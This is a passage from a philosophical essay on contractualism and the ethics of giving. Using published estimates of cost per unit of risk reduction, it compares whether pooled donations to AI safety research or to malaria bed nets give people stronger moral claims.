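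He also explains why people overlook the steps. One more switch might only raise how often the victim complains of mild discomfort, from ten times in a hundred to eleven. Or the victim might feel no difference between 66 and 67 switches when he compares them directly, yet find that 66 feels the same as no current and 67 does not.

### Whether one drop can matter

*No Free Lunch*, by Barnett, summarises a 2011 reply in which Nefsky separates two arguments in Kagan's case. One concerns the pain itself and resembles the ancient paradox about baldness. Pulling out one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet pulling out all of them does. Not everyone concludes that the loss of some particular hair must make him bald, and someone who thinks that pain has similarly blurred boundaries need not accept that a particular switch makes it worse.

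The other argument concerns the victim's answers, which must change at some switch. Nefsky questions whether they are a perfect record of his sensations. The victim might hesitate at switch 412 and not at 411 simply because he had to start hesitating somewhere.

In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Chappell argues that examples like these are always misdescribed. He thinks that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few of them trigger large changes, and that the expected value is much the same either way. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr agrees with Nefsky that Kagan's argument has serious shortcomings, but denies that she has shown his conclusion to be false.

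Barnett reaches the same conclusion as Kagan without relying on anyone's reports of pain. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that one drop can never affect how badly a thirsty person suffers. Ten thousand travellers have 5,000 pints to share, no canteen holds more than a pint, and they have found the distribution that relieves the most suffering. Taking one drop from everyone who has water would yield at least half a pint, since at least 5,000 people must have some. If that water goes to one traveller who needs it, she suffers less and nobody else suffers more, so the original distribution did not relieve the most suffering.

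Barnett offers a second case to answer the objection that suffering is too imprecise for there to be a best distribution. Ten thousand equally thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the bottom step holds one drop, the next holds two, and so on up to ten thousand drops, a full pint, at the top. Then everybody moves down a step except the traveller at the bottom, who goes to the top. She gains almost a pint, and each of the others loses one drop, which supposedly doesn't make their suffering any worse. Total suffering should therefore have fallen. But there is still one traveller on every step, and if they are all alike, it can't have fallen. After ten thousand such moves everybody would be back where they started, though each move supposedly reduced total suffering.

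Barnett's argument is hard to reject because it assumes only that total suffering falls when one person suffers much less and nobody suffers more. *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, by Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson, strengthens the argument but also suggests a way for Barnett's opponents to avoid its conclusion.

A contractualist could accept all this and still buy nets. Barnett separates the question of whether one drop makes a difference from the question of whether giving ten thousand people a drop each matters as much as giving one person a pint. He is drawn to the view that concentrated help counts for more, even when the total relief is equal. Voorhoeve's account of relevance would support that view, because nobody could permissibly secure a drop for herself if that deprived someone else of a pint. Barnett leaves the question open because Voorhoeve's account has problems.

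### When the chance is not one in N

Budolfson objects to Kagan's arithmetic on different grounds. He denies that a person's chance of tipping the balance is generally one in N. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and passes the rest to a neighbour who burns them in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month, so one sale could lead to 5,000 more shirts. For a customer to add one shirt on average, her purchase would need a one in 5,000 chance of taking him past 18,000. Given his sales history, the chance is far smaller.

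A rough calculation shows how much smaller. Suppose that monthly sales are normally distributed around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, which is generous given that sales have never left their usual range. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is then about one in 80 billion, and one more purchase adds, on average, about a sixteen-millionth of a shirt.

Budolfson thinks that similar buffers keep a single shopper's choices from affecting factory farms. For example, grocers sell out-of-date meat for dog food, and waste absorbs small changes in demand. Even small buffers are enough if they are reliable. He compares them to a candidate's known lead in a large election, which makes it extremely unlikely that one vote decides the result.

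Chappell doubts that real buffers are so predictable. He adds in *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) that a buffer big enough to absorb one person's act will also absorb the acts of a small group. In a month when Richard would otherwise sell 15,500 shirts, 2,000 extra customers would have no more effect than one. So pooling contributions doesn't guarantee an effect, because the group may also be too small to get past the buffer.

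By the same reasoning, an act can also have more than the average effect. If Richard's sales varied around 18,000 instead, with the same standard deviation, one more purchase would have about a one in 1,250 chance of causing the bigger print run and would add four shirts on average. Kagan's formula gives the average effect over the whole range, and a person who knows roughly where she is in that range should expect a different effect.

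### What kind of effect the gift has

The figure of one in two billion for the $5,000 gift is based on the assumption that every dollar buys an equal part of the reduction. This is Kagan's averaging applied to AI safety, and it treats the gift as equally likely to fall anywhere in the billion dollars.

The gift's effect is most plausibly a small chance of a very large difference. A catastrophe that would kill everybody either happens or doesn't, and no donor can make it happen slightly less. The money probably has to pass through several triggers on the way, as a chicken purchase does. Michael St Jules's figure of at most two researchers for $100,000 a year implies at least $50,000 for each. At exactly that price, the gift has about a one in ten chance of paying for a year's work that would not otherwise happen. If the year's work lowers everyone's risk by one in 200 million, as it does on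 the equal-parts assumption, then the gift's expected effect on each person is

1/10 × 1/200,000,000 = 1/2,000,000,000.

Some of the steps may be gradual, since each paper adds a little to what researchers know. But the catastrophe will either kill a living person or not, and that is what eventually matters to her. Nefsky's doubts about pain therefore have little bearing on the donor's choice, and the donor doesn't need Barnett's staircase to show that her gift could matter.

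As in Drops of Water, the donor spreads her help very thinly. For someone who measures claims ex ante, choosing between nets and AI safety is quite like choosing between giving one man a pint and giving ten thousand men a drop each. But if Barnett is right, each man who drinks a drop gets a tiny amount of relief, whereas the donor's help will either save its beneficiaries' lives or do nothing for them.

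Budolfson's objection applies here in full, and there are several possible buffers. A large funder may cover any shortfall in a research group's budget, so the $5,000 would only free the same amount of the funder's money for something else. Advanced AI may be so easy or so hard to control that a bit more research would never change the outcome. Research may also be useless unless AI developers act on it, which would put the donor in the same position as one of the three nurses.

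But the donor has nothing like Richard's sales records from which to estimate how far away a threshold is. Spreading the probability evenly is more defensible for her than for his customers, though it is still a guess, and the true figure could be much higher or much lower than one in two billion.

### Who needs pooling

A donor who adds up expected lives doesn't need to pool her gift with others'. Her $5,000 saves four expected lives at $1,250 each, and the whole billion dollars saves 800,000 at the same cost per life. Pooling multiplies both the benefit and the cost by 200,000, so AI safety saves more expected lives per dollar than nets either way. If she has evidence that the next $5,000 will do more or less than an average $5,000, she should use the marginal figure. The pooled figure would mislead her, just as counting a fifth of the credit misled the fifth rescuer.

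Pooling matters to someone who rounds small quantities to zero before adding them up. A shopkeeper who rounds each sale to the nearest dollar could sell a million ten-cent sweets and record no income. It is the same kind of mistake to say that one drop of water does nothing for a thirsty man and conclude that nobody has a reason to pour. Barnett's staircase exposes this mistake well.

But a donor can dismiss a chance of one in two billion as negligible without misjudging its size. Kagan and Barnett try to show that small contributions can have real effects, and she already agrees. She disagrees with the donor who adds up expected lives about how much a very small chance should count, so her verdict may depend on whether she judges her own gift or the joint effort.

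## Adding up donors and adding up beneficiaries

A contractualist refuses to add up the claims of different people, but can still accept pooling, which adds up the contributions of different donors. Suppose four donors each pay a quarter of the price of an operation that saves Ann's life, and four other donors each cure a different stranger's headache. The first four donations can be pooled because they all benefit Ann, but adding up the headache cures would mean combining the claims of four different people.

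Write e(i, j) for the amount by which donor i's gift raises person j's chance of survival. Someone who aggregates picks one gift and adds up its effects on everyone it helps:

e(i, 1) + e(i, 2) + e(i, 3) + …

Someone who pools picks one person and adds up what every donor does for her:

e(1, j) + e(2, j) + e(3, j) + …

Adding up the effects of individual donors can give the wrong total when their gifts depend on one another. If Ann's surgeon accepts only full payment and all four donors' gifts are needed to reach it, each gift saves her life, given the other three. Adding the four effects then gives four lives saved, although only Ann's is. So it is safer to measure Ann's pooled claim by how much better her prospects are if everyone in the group gives than if nobody does.

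Neither of the two reasons for refusing to add up the passengers' lateness in Late Train counts against pooling donors' contributions. Nobody suffers the sum of the passengers' delays, but each living person gets the whole reduction in her own risk, however many donors paid for it. It also does not seem disrespectful to a sick child to count everything another person stands to gain. Refusing to pool can look worse, because each victim of Parfit's thousand torturers would then have a thousand trivial complaints and no serious one.

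Still, a ban on aggregating beneficiaries' claims doesn't require pooling donors' contributions. On Curran's account, a person has a complaint about a decision if one of the available options would leave her better off. The donor with $5,000 can't choose whether the rest of the field exists. A contractualist who pools contributions has to explain why one donor should answer to claims that only a group could satisfy.

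### What a net does for one person

Michael St Jules's comparison of $100,000 with $100 million suggests that each new gift to AI safety enlarges the claims of the same people, while a new gift for nets mostly adds claims of about the same size from other people.

To put numbers on this, one needs a figure for what a net does for each person who sleeps under it. The earlier figure of one in 680 gave a net's whole benefit to one child, but families share nets. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) quotes an AMF document in which 31 million nets protect 55 million people, or about 1.77 people per net. GiveWell's grant pays for 92 million nets, but only about 46 million of them are additional. The Global Fund, which pays for malaria programmes in many countries, would otherwise have bought some nets itself and will now spend that money on delivering them. GiveWell expects 67,000 fewer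 deaths, so the average person under an additional net gains

67,000 / (46,000,000 × 1.77) ≈ 8.2 in 10,000.

The donor's $5,000 buys a gain of that size for about 1,480 people.

Young children gain much more than the average. According to GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)*, children under five make up roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the people who sleep under nets. GiveWell expects a December 2024 grant for 35 million nets in four countries to save about 17,000 children under five and 10,000 older people, according to its *Against Malaria Foundation* page on the grant. If the Congo grant follows the same pattern, it gives a child under five about a 3 in 1,000 chance of being saved, and an older person about 4 in 10,000.

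The answer is similar for the effect of nets on malaria deaths. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24 to 56 per cent, depending on where she lives. If her yearly risk is 0.88 per cent, this lowers it by 2 to 5 in 1,000. Someone who compares one person's claim with another's should use the child's figure, because she has the strongest claim to a net.

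### When more donors buy nets

If the donors behind the whole $276 million grant count as one group, they protect about 81 million people instead of 1,480, but the average person still gains 8.2 in 10,000. More money might lower the average. GiveWell puts yearly malaria mortality among children under five at 0.47 per cent in Chad and 0.25 per cent in Zambia, so a net in either country prevents fewer deaths than one in the Congo.

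Repeated gifts to the same families do enlarge their claims, up to a point. GiveWell found that more than 80 per cent of Congolese children under one slept under a net in the months after a campaign, and about 50 per cent did two years later. It predicts about 20 per cent after three years. The grant therefore includes about $54 million to run second campaigns in up to five provinces 24 months after the first, instead of 30.

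A series of campaigns could at most keep a child under an effective net from birth until her fifth birthday. Without nets, her risk of dying from malaria over those five years would be 4.4 per cent, at 0.88 per cent a year, and nets would lower it by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. So even if she may add up the gifts of everyone who ever pays for her nets, her claim is perhaps four to eight times as strong as her claim to one net. Pooling a billion dollars of AI safety gifts makes each person's claim 200,000 times as strong as their claim to one $5,000 gift.

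The net donor may not need anyone else's help to do this. At GiveWell's older estimate of $20 to $25 for each additional child under five who sleeps under a net, three rounds of nets cost roughly $70 per child. If AMF let her choose the children, she could protect about 70 of them for most of their first five years.

Pooling matters more if the donor's gift works, as Rethink Priorities suggests, like giving nets to people picked at random from a region. AMF told GiveWell that without its money 16 provinces, with 74 million people, would get no nets. If any of those people might receive one of the donor's 830 nets, each person's ex ante claim on her gift is only

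1.2 / 74,000,000 ≈ 1/60,000,000.

This would make it easy to rig the comparison. A cut of one in 10,000 by the whole AI safety field is about 6,000 times as large as one in 60 million, so an AI safety donor would come out ahead if she counted her whole field's gifts but only one net donor's. But the net donors together can supply all 16 provinces, which brings each person's gain back to around 8 in 10,000. A donor who pools gifts on one side should therefore pool them on the other.

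### The break-even cut in risk

The philosopher Petra Kosonen offers an estimate for AI safety that comes with a price. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that even people who ignore very small probabilities should care most about the far future. She assumes a 0.1 per cent risk that AI causes extinction in the next hundred years, and supposes that a billion dollars of AI safety spending would remove one per cent of that risk:

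0.1% × 1% = 1/100,000.

Her figure is deliberately conservative, at a tenth of the one in 10,000 the donor has been assuming. On that figure, one $5,000 gift would lower each person's risk by 5 in 100 billion, about 16 million times less than the average recipient of a net gains. The whole billion dollars would lower it by one in 100,000, still 82 times less. The pooled claim is about 300 times weaker than that of a child under five.

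A Congolese child is also one of the eight billion people AI safety protects. On these figures, one bed net raises her chance of survival about 300 times as much as a billion dollars of AI safety research does.

A billion dollars would have to cut everyone's risk by 8.2 in 10,000, or about 0.08 percentage points, for the pooled claim to equal the average net recipient's, and by about 0.3 points to equal a young child's. The result isn't very sensitive to the figures for nets. If, in round numbers, $5,000 buys 1,000 nets, protects 1,800 people and averts one death, each person's risk of death falls by 5.6 in 10,000. The pooled claim is then 56 times weaker than a recipient's, and the two would be equal if a billion dollars cut everyone's risk by 0.056 points. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for the AMF grants of 2022 to 2024, which puts the break-even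 cut at about 0.06 points.

A donor who adds up expected lives needs a much smaller cut in risk to prefer AI safety. Her $5,000 would save 1.2 lives through nets, and the same number through AI safety if a billion dollars cut the risk to eight billion people by 3 in 100,000, or 0.003 percentage points. At Kosonen's figure, the gift would save only 0.4 living people in expectation, so this donor should buy nets too, unless she also counts people who aren't yet born. Kosonen counts them and calculates that AI safety beats nets if humanity lasts another 265 years at a population of 11 billion.

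For estimates between 0.003 and 0.08 points per billion dollars, a donor who adds up the expected lives saved among people now alive funds AI safety, while a contractualist who pools the gifts and compares claims one against one buys nets. Pooling limits their disagreement to this range of estimates, which people could in principle argue about, but doesn't eliminate it.

The break-even cut also depends on how much money goes into the pool. If ten billion dollars achieved ten times as much as one billion, each billion would need to cut the risk by only 0.008 points to match the average net recipient's gain. At Kosonen's rate, the pool would have to reach $82 billion to match that gain, if the last billion worked as well as the first. The answer therefore also depends on the rule for deciding whose money counts.

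### Estimates of what the money buys

Other published figures lead to very different answers. Kosonen's 0.1 per cent is far below the median expert estimate of 5 per cent. If a billion dollars removes one per cent of a 5 per cent risk, everyone's risk falls by 5 in 10,000. St Jules's figure is higher still, a reduction of more than a percentage point for $100 million.

| Estimate | Cut in each person's risk | One $5,000 gift's share | Pooled claim against the average net recipient's | Pooled claim against a young child's |
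|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosonen, 0.1% risk, $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 billion | 82 times weaker | 300 times weaker |
| Rethink Priorities, if it costs $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 billion | 8 times weaker | 30 times weaker |
| Kosonen's method, 5% risk, $1 billion | 5 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 million | 1.6 times weaker | 6 times weaker |
| St Jules, $100 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 million | 12 times stronger | 3 times stronger |

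The pooled claim is stronger than a bed net recipient's only with the figure from St Jules. Even with that figure, a single $5,000 gift gives each person a claim about 1,600 times weaker than the average bed net recipient's, so a donor who judges her gift alone would buy nets whichever row of the table she used.

Partial aggregation can favour AI safety at lower estimates, because the pooled claims need only be strong enough to be relevant. At the 5 per cent risk, a pooled claim is a sixth as strong as a young child's. Many people would say that someone may keep a cut of 5 in 10,000 in her own risk of death, even if giving it up would cut a stranger's risk by 3 in 1,000, so the claim may pass the Sacrifice Test. Nobody would say the same of a cut of one in 400 million. If the pooled claims are relevant, the choice depends on how many people each option would save. A billion dollars would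 save four million living people in expectation, compared with about 240,000 through nets at GiveWell's current price.

At one in 10,000, the pooled claim is 30 times weaker than the child's, so it is harder to call relevant. But a reader who would help the 200 people instead of Amy, despite a 50-fold gap between each of their claims and hers, might still consider it relevant.

These estimates are based on assumptions and impressions, and nobody has a record of prevented extinctions to check them against. Kosonen multiplied one assumption by another, Rethink Priorities reported what people commonly assume, and St Jules gave his impression of what other people believe. The highest per-dollar figure in the table is 10,000 times the lowest. If Fischer is right to worry that some of the work increases the risk, the true figure for some projects is zero or negative.

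The evidence for nets is also imperfect, but the uncertainty is much smaller. GiveWell bases its estimate of their effect on a systematic review of studies in several countries, and has checked it against a Congolese household survey. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that mortality under five was 16 per cent lower for children born in the year after a net campaign than for those born just before. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so this comparison alone can't rule out that the nets had no effect.

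GiveWell's best guess is that the Congo grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, with a middle range of 5.4 to 20.8 times. A pessimist might therefore put the benefit of a net at a third of the best guess, but she would have to put it at an eightieth to bring the average recipient's claim down to Kosonen's pooled claim.

The estimates for AI safety also overstate the claims of people alive today. Kosonen's 0.1 per cent covers a hundred years, and few living adults will see more than half of them. If half the risk falls within a person's lifetime, her pooled claim is half as strong as the table shows, and older people's claims are weaker still. Someone who expects the danger within twenty years can ignore this correction.

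### The ceiling on a pooled claim

Arthur's gift already halves his country's one-in-a-million risk, so if every other donor in the world joined him, they could at most double each citizen's claim by removing the rest. That claim would still be a million times weaker than a dying patient's, so pooling donations could never make the research competitive.

Curran's reply that the antecedent risk matters little is a good answer to a donor who judges her gift alone. Her 5 in 100 billion is negligible next to a net recipient's gain whether extinction has a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of happening. For a donor who pools, the size of the risk limits how strong the claims can become:

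| Antecedent risk | Share the field must remove to match the average net recipient | Share it must remove to match a child under five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.1% | 82% | Impossible |
| 5% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

Toby Ord estimates the risk from asteroids at one in a million. If he is right, even a perfect defence against them would give each person a claim about 820 times weaker than that of the average bed net recipient. Contractualists can therefore turn down gifts for asteroid defence without knowing how well the defence works or how many people pay for it. They can't do the same for AI safety unless they are confident that the risk from AI is very low.

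Kosonen's 0.1 per cent is a middle case, in which the field would have to remove 82 per cent of the risk to match the average recipient and could never match a young child. If each billion dollars removed one per cent of whatever risk remained, removing 82 per cent would take about $170 billion. If the risk were 5 per cent, removing about a sixteenth of it would be enough to match the child. So it matters to a contractualist who pools whether the risk is 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent, even though no single donor can do much about either.

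The ceiling is still too low if the competing claim belongs to one of Arthur's patients instead of a child without a net. If AI had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and the field could remove that risk completely, each person's claim would be about a fifth as strong as the patient's. Someone who accepts full non-aggregation would have to save the one patient and let the whole country run a 20 per cent risk of extinction. Under partial aggregation, a claim a fifth as strong is plausibly relevant, and then the citizens' claims together easily outweigh those of ten patients.

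### Expecting to save someone

Curran's ex post test is harder for the field to pass. It requires that whoever pays for the work can reasonably expect it to prevent a comparable harm. If the AI safety field were much more effective than Kosonen assumes and cut the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, each living person's pooled ex ante claim would be stronger than a young child's claim to a net. But there would still be a 99 per cent chance that the field saved nobody, either because no catastrophe was coming or because the research failed to stop it.

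So a donor who points to the whole field still can't tell a child's mother that she expects the effort to save anyone. The donor could say that about nets, because her 830 nets have about a 70 per cent chance of saving at least one person, and $20,000 worth would have a more than 99 per cent chance if the deaths are independent.

Pooling hardly changes a young child's ex ante claim to a net, but it brings the ex post claim of whoever would die without one close to full strength. A donor to AI safety can use pooling to compete with nets ex ante, because the gain from a net is only a few parts in a thousand, but ex post she has to compete with preventing a near-certain death.

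Curran doesn't attach a number to reasonable expectation. If it means that success is more likely than not, the field passes only if it cuts the probability of extinction by more than 50 percentage points, so the risk without the field's work would have to be above 50 per cent. If that risk were 5 per cent, even a field that was certain to prevent the catastrophe would have only a 5 per cent chance of saving anyone. Someone could set a lower threshold, such as a 1 per cent chance, but would have to explain why a parent should accept it.

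This limit does not apply to Curran's programme of lottery tickets, because each ticket is for a different lottery. AI safety donors are all trying to prevent the same catastrophe, so the chance that new donors save anyone cannot exceed the chance that the catastrophe would have happened without them.

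## What happens if every donor applies the single-donation test

If one donor is right to turn down AI safety because her $5,000 barely changes anyone's risk, then so is every other donor with $5,000. If they all turned it down for that reason, nobody would pay for work that protects people only when many contribute, and everyone could end up in more danger than if the donors had paid. That would be an awkward result for a test that is supposed to be about what each person stands to gain.

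Scanlon seems well placed to avoid it, because the principles he tests are meant for the general regulation of behaviour, so one has to ask what life would be like if people generally followed them. In *Nonlegislative Justification*, a paper against treating morality as a kind of lawmaking, Murphy quotes a passage where Scanlon says that whether a principle is acceptable depends on the effects of particular acts, of people generally acting on the principle, and of "having agents be licensed and directed to think" as it requires.

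Some burdens fall on people only because a principle is widely accepted. Murphy's example is a principle that lets doctors take a kidney from one person by force to save another's life. If we compare only the two people most affected, the principle looks acceptable, since one loses a kidney and the other would otherwise die. But if everyone accepted it, everyone would be constantly anxious and mistrustful, including the people who keep both kidneys. On Scanlon's test, each of them can cite that fear as a reason to reject the principle, although no single operation causes it.

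The same reasoning applies to the principle that each donation should go to whoever gains most from it. No single gift made on this principle noticeably harms the people who would die in a catastrophe. But if every donor follows it, nobody works on prevention, and each of those people loses all the protection that the joint effort would have given her. She can object to the principle because of that whole loss. A child without a bed net can answer that she too would lose a great deal if every donor paid for prevention first, because nobody would then give her a net. Judging principles by what happens when every donor follows them therefore means comparing the whole effect of each kind of giving, and prevention won't necessarily come out ahead.

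### Nobody left to prevent a war

In a comment on the Rethink Priorities essay, a reader named Eli suggested that a society where everyone took contractualism to heart might struggle to coordinate on any large problem where each individual makes little difference, such as climate change or war between great powers.

Fischer replied that we have to consider the alternatives. He was asking whether people owe it to anyone to coordinate on climate change when others are starving or have serious preventable diseases, not whether they may do so. Given those needs, he thought it much more plausible that we don't owe anyone work on climate change.

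Eli found this bizarre. If everyone followed a theory that tells people not to work on climate change whenever they could help one identifiable person in serious need, nobody would do the work. The people who might have become climate scientists would take well-paid jobs and send the money to AMF.

Another reader pointed out that AMF can't absorb unlimited money, because everyone who needs a net would soon have one if even a tenth of the richest tenth of the world gave significantly to it. A tenth of the richest tenth is about 80 million people, and $1,000 from each would buy about 13 billion nets at $6 a net, more than one for everybody alive. The reader thought a revised version of Eli's objection still works, because contractualists would have to spend almost unlimited resources on a single identifiable victim before working on large-scale problems or having any fun.

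The revised objection is a good one, and the problem it raises gets worse if donors judge each gift alone. When the nets run out, the money moves to the next strongest claim, and a chance of one in two billion ranks very low. A smoke alarm that cut one person's risk of death by one in a million would give her a claim 2,000 times as strong. If she would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, the $5,000 gift to AI safety is worth half a cent to her. A donor who compared claims one against one would therefore do better to buy a thousand strangers a coffee, since each coffee is worth more than half a cent to the person who drinks it.

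Fischer's talk of what we owe suggests a way out. Contractualism covers only what people owe to each other, so a donor who has given everything she owes could spend the rest on whatever she thinks worthwhile, including AI safety. This works only if the duty to help has a limit. Scanlon thinks it does, because the burdens of rescue add up for the rescuer. Murphy is doubtful. Hardly anyone does what this duty requires, so there will always be another person in desperate need. Unless the limit is very high, it is hard to see how a donor who has reached it could justify turning him away just by comparing her burden with his.

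### A million donors and one catastrophe

Eli objects that the single-donation test would have bad results if everyone used it. A contractualist could answer that the results are bad only if we add up lives. A better objection would therefore describe a case where the results are bad for each person, and such a case isn't hard to construct.

A country has ten million inhabitants, and one in ten of them will catch a disease that is fatal without treatment. A million donors live abroad. Each can either pay for the treatment of one identified patient or give the money to a project against a catastrophe that has a 50 per cent chance of killing everybody in the country some years later. Each gift to the project cuts that risk by 5 in 10 million. If every donor gives to it, the cut is

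1,000,000 × 5/10,000,000 = 0.5,

and the risk is gone.

If all the other donors pay for treatments and one donor does the same, her patient goes from certain death to an even chance of surviving both the disease and the catastrophe. If she gives to the project instead, each inhabitant's chance of survival rises by one in two million, so the patient's claim is a million times stronger. If all the others fund the project, the patient's claim doubles, because the catastrophe will almost certainly not happen. Under the test, she should therefore treat the patient whatever the others do.

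Here is what happens to someone living in the country, as it looks before anyone knows who will fall ill:

| Share of donors who fund the project | Chance of surviving the disease | Chance of surviving the catastrophe | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| All | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Each inhabitant has a 50 per cent chance of survival if all the donors apply the test, and a 90 per cent chance if they all ignore it. In the second case, the other 10 per cent is the chance of catching the disease and dying untreated.

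In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone follows it successfully, they thereby achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. In one of his examples, parents can each give their own child a small benefit or somebody else's child a larger one. If they all put their own child first, every child gets less. Parfit thought this counts against common-sense morality, under which parents should do this, and that we should revise it. He also noted that a theory cannot directly defeat itself in this way if it gives everyone the same aim. In the donor example, someone who adds up expected lives finds that a treatment saves half a life, given the later risk, while a gift to the project saves about five. She therefore funds the project, and if all the donors reason as she does, they get the best result.

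### Before and after anyone falls ill

The example changes both the number of gifts and what the person judging them knows. The donor judged a single gift, and she already knew who her patient was. In the table, an inhabitant who doesn't yet know whether she will be ill judges a million gifts. It helps to make these changes one at a time.

Suppose that the donors decide together, but everyone already knows who is ill. On survival alone, a patient's claim to treatment is then as strong as a healthy person's claim to the project. The patient will certainly die without treatment, but if she gets it she still has to live through the catastrophe. Treatment therefore raises her chance of surviving both the illness and the catastrophe from 0 to 0.5, so her claim has a strength of 0.5, not 1. Funding the project raises a healthy person's chance of survival by the same amount, from 0.5 to 1.

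The patient's claim is stronger if the years before the catastrophe count. Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live and the catastrophe would come after 20. Treatment gives a patient 20 years and an even chance of another 20, or 30 years in expectation. The project gives a healthy person an extra 50 per cent chance of the last 20 years, or 10 in expectation. So under full non-aggregation, even the million donors together must treat the patients. Counting only survival would give the same result if the catastrophe had a 40 per cent chance of happening, since a patient would then gain a 0.6 chance of survival and a healthy person 0.4.

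Suppose instead that a single donor has to commit her money before anyone falls ill. Each inhabitant has a one in ten million chance of being the person she treats, and that person then has an even chance of surviving the catastrophe, so the gift raises each inhabitant's chance of survival by one in 20 million. A gift to the project raises it by one in two million. The donor should therefore fund the project, and she can conclude this without counting anyone else's gift. When everybody has the same prospects, comparing ex ante claims one against one gives the same answer as adding up expected lives.

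For someone who counts the earlier years, the verdicts are:

| View, and what people know | One gift | All million gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Full non-aggregation, nobody knows who will fall ill | Project | Project |
| Full non-aggregation, everyone knows who is ill | Treatment | Treatment |
| Partial aggregation, everyone knows who is ill | Treatment | Project |

Under full non-aggregation, pooling makes no difference in this example, and the answer depends only on whether people know who will need help. Under partial aggregation, pooling matters. There are nine million healthy people and one million patients, and each healthy person's claim to the whole project is a third as strong as a patient's, which is plausibly strong enough to be relevant. But a healthy person's claim to a single gift is negligible. This is a serious problem for people who accept partial aggregation, because their view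 requires each of them to treat her patient but requires them as a group to do the opposite.

Not knowing who will fall ill matters only if we measure claims ex ante. An ex post contractualist would say that a million people are certain to fall ill and have the same strong claims whether or not anyone can name them yet.

Donors who choose between malaria nets and AI safety are usually closer to the case in which everyone knows who is ill. They can't name the children who will die of malaria, but they know that children in the Congo are at risk and pensioners in Norway are not. These donors may not face collective defeat, since on most published estimates even the pooled claim to AI safety is weaker than the claim of someone who would receive a net.

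### What people would have agreed to earlier

A defender of the project might say that the patients would have accepted it if the donors had asked them before they fell ill. All ten million inhabitants would have had reason to sign an agreement that raised their chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9.

The philosopher Johann Frick, whose defence of the ex ante measure Rethink Priorities follows, has a principle that rules this out, which he calls the decomposition test. Roughly, a procedure with several stages is justified only if each act in it is justifiable to everyone when the agent performs it. Without this test, the ex ante measure would justify a lottery that picks one person for a fatal medical experiment that will save many others. The lottery fails the test because, although everyone's prospects improve if everyone enters, someone must eventually experiment on a particular person who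 will die of it. Vaccination passes because nobody knows who will react badly, so each injection is in the interest of the person who receives it.

The agreement to fund the project fails the test. By the time the donors pay, the patients have been identified, and each donor has to refuse to help one of them in order to improve other people's chances by one in two million. The test seems right about the experiment, but it can't neutrally settle whether donors may pool their gifts, because it already requires each act to pass separately.

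Curran takes the opposite approach in her defence of programmes against natural disasters. She relies on the fact that ex post justifications don't decompose, so a group of acts may be justified even when the individual acts are not. Philosophers usually treat this as a flaw in the ex post measure. A contractualist who pools gifts has to accept something similar, and then has to explain why the fatal experiment isn't justified as part of a programme that benefits everyone. The obvious answer is that the experimenter kills someone while the donor only fails to help, but this answer relies on more than comparing gains and losses.

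The decomposition test also makes the timing of a gift oddly important. It allows a donor to fund the project in January, before the doctors have made any diagnoses, but in June it requires her to treat a patient instead. If she wants to fund the project in June, she is better off not opening the letter that tells her who is ill.

### Many small choices by one person

Partial aggregation can give conflicting verdicts on the parts and the whole even when only one person is choosing. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) uses cases involving risk to argue that no partially aggregative view can be adequate.

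Suppose a doctor has a million doses of a drug. Each dose can either cure one person's migraine or reduce another patient's risk of death by one in a million. That patient, Dana, will certainly die if she gets none. The doctor considers the first dose on its own. Many people would think a migraine worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death, so she cures the migraine. She reasons the same way about every other dose, and Dana dies. If the doctor had considered all the doses at once, partial aggregation would have required her to save Dana, however many migraines that left uncured.

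In a reply, *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) shows that risk isn't essential to the problem, because exactly parallel arguments apply where nothing is uncertain. One could replace each slice of risk with a slight worsening of Dana's pain. Wu argues that partial aggregation really conflicts with a set of principles about choices over time, and that those principles are doubtful for other reasons. One reason is that they clash with common intuitions about prerogatives, which are permissions to favour one's own interests. For instance, someone may be entitled to ignore any one of a thousand appeals for $10 and still do wrong by ignoring them all.

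This may be enough to save partial aggregation as a theory, but it doesn't make the doctor's conduct look any better, since she controls all million doses and can foresee where her reasoning leads. The donors in the example have an excuse that she lacks, because each of them controls one gift.

### Wanting to make a difference

Some donors who have never heard of contractualism also judge their gifts one at a time, because they want to make a difference. In *On the Desire to Make a Difference*, Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas contrast this desire with the desire for the world to go better. The two desires lead to different choices when a donor is averse to risk in the difference that she herself makes.

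Suppose each of a million donors can either save one life for certain or take a one per cent chance of saving 200, and the gambles are independent. A donor who hates the idea of achieving nothing will choose the certain life, although the gamble saves two lives on average. If all the donors do this, they save a million people, when by gambling they would have saved about two million, and almost certainly more than 1.9 million. Each donor's caution protects her from the risk of wasting her money but does not make the overall result safer.

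Greaves and her co-authors also show that such a donor may choose an option that is worse no matter how one feels about risk in the world as a whole. Say a charity will save ten people if a coin lands heads and nobody if it lands tails. A donor can pay to change the plan so that the charity saves nobody on heads and eleven people on tails. An even chance of saving eleven people is clearly better than an even chance of saving ten. But the donor may decline to pay because her money has an even chance of leading to ten deaths.

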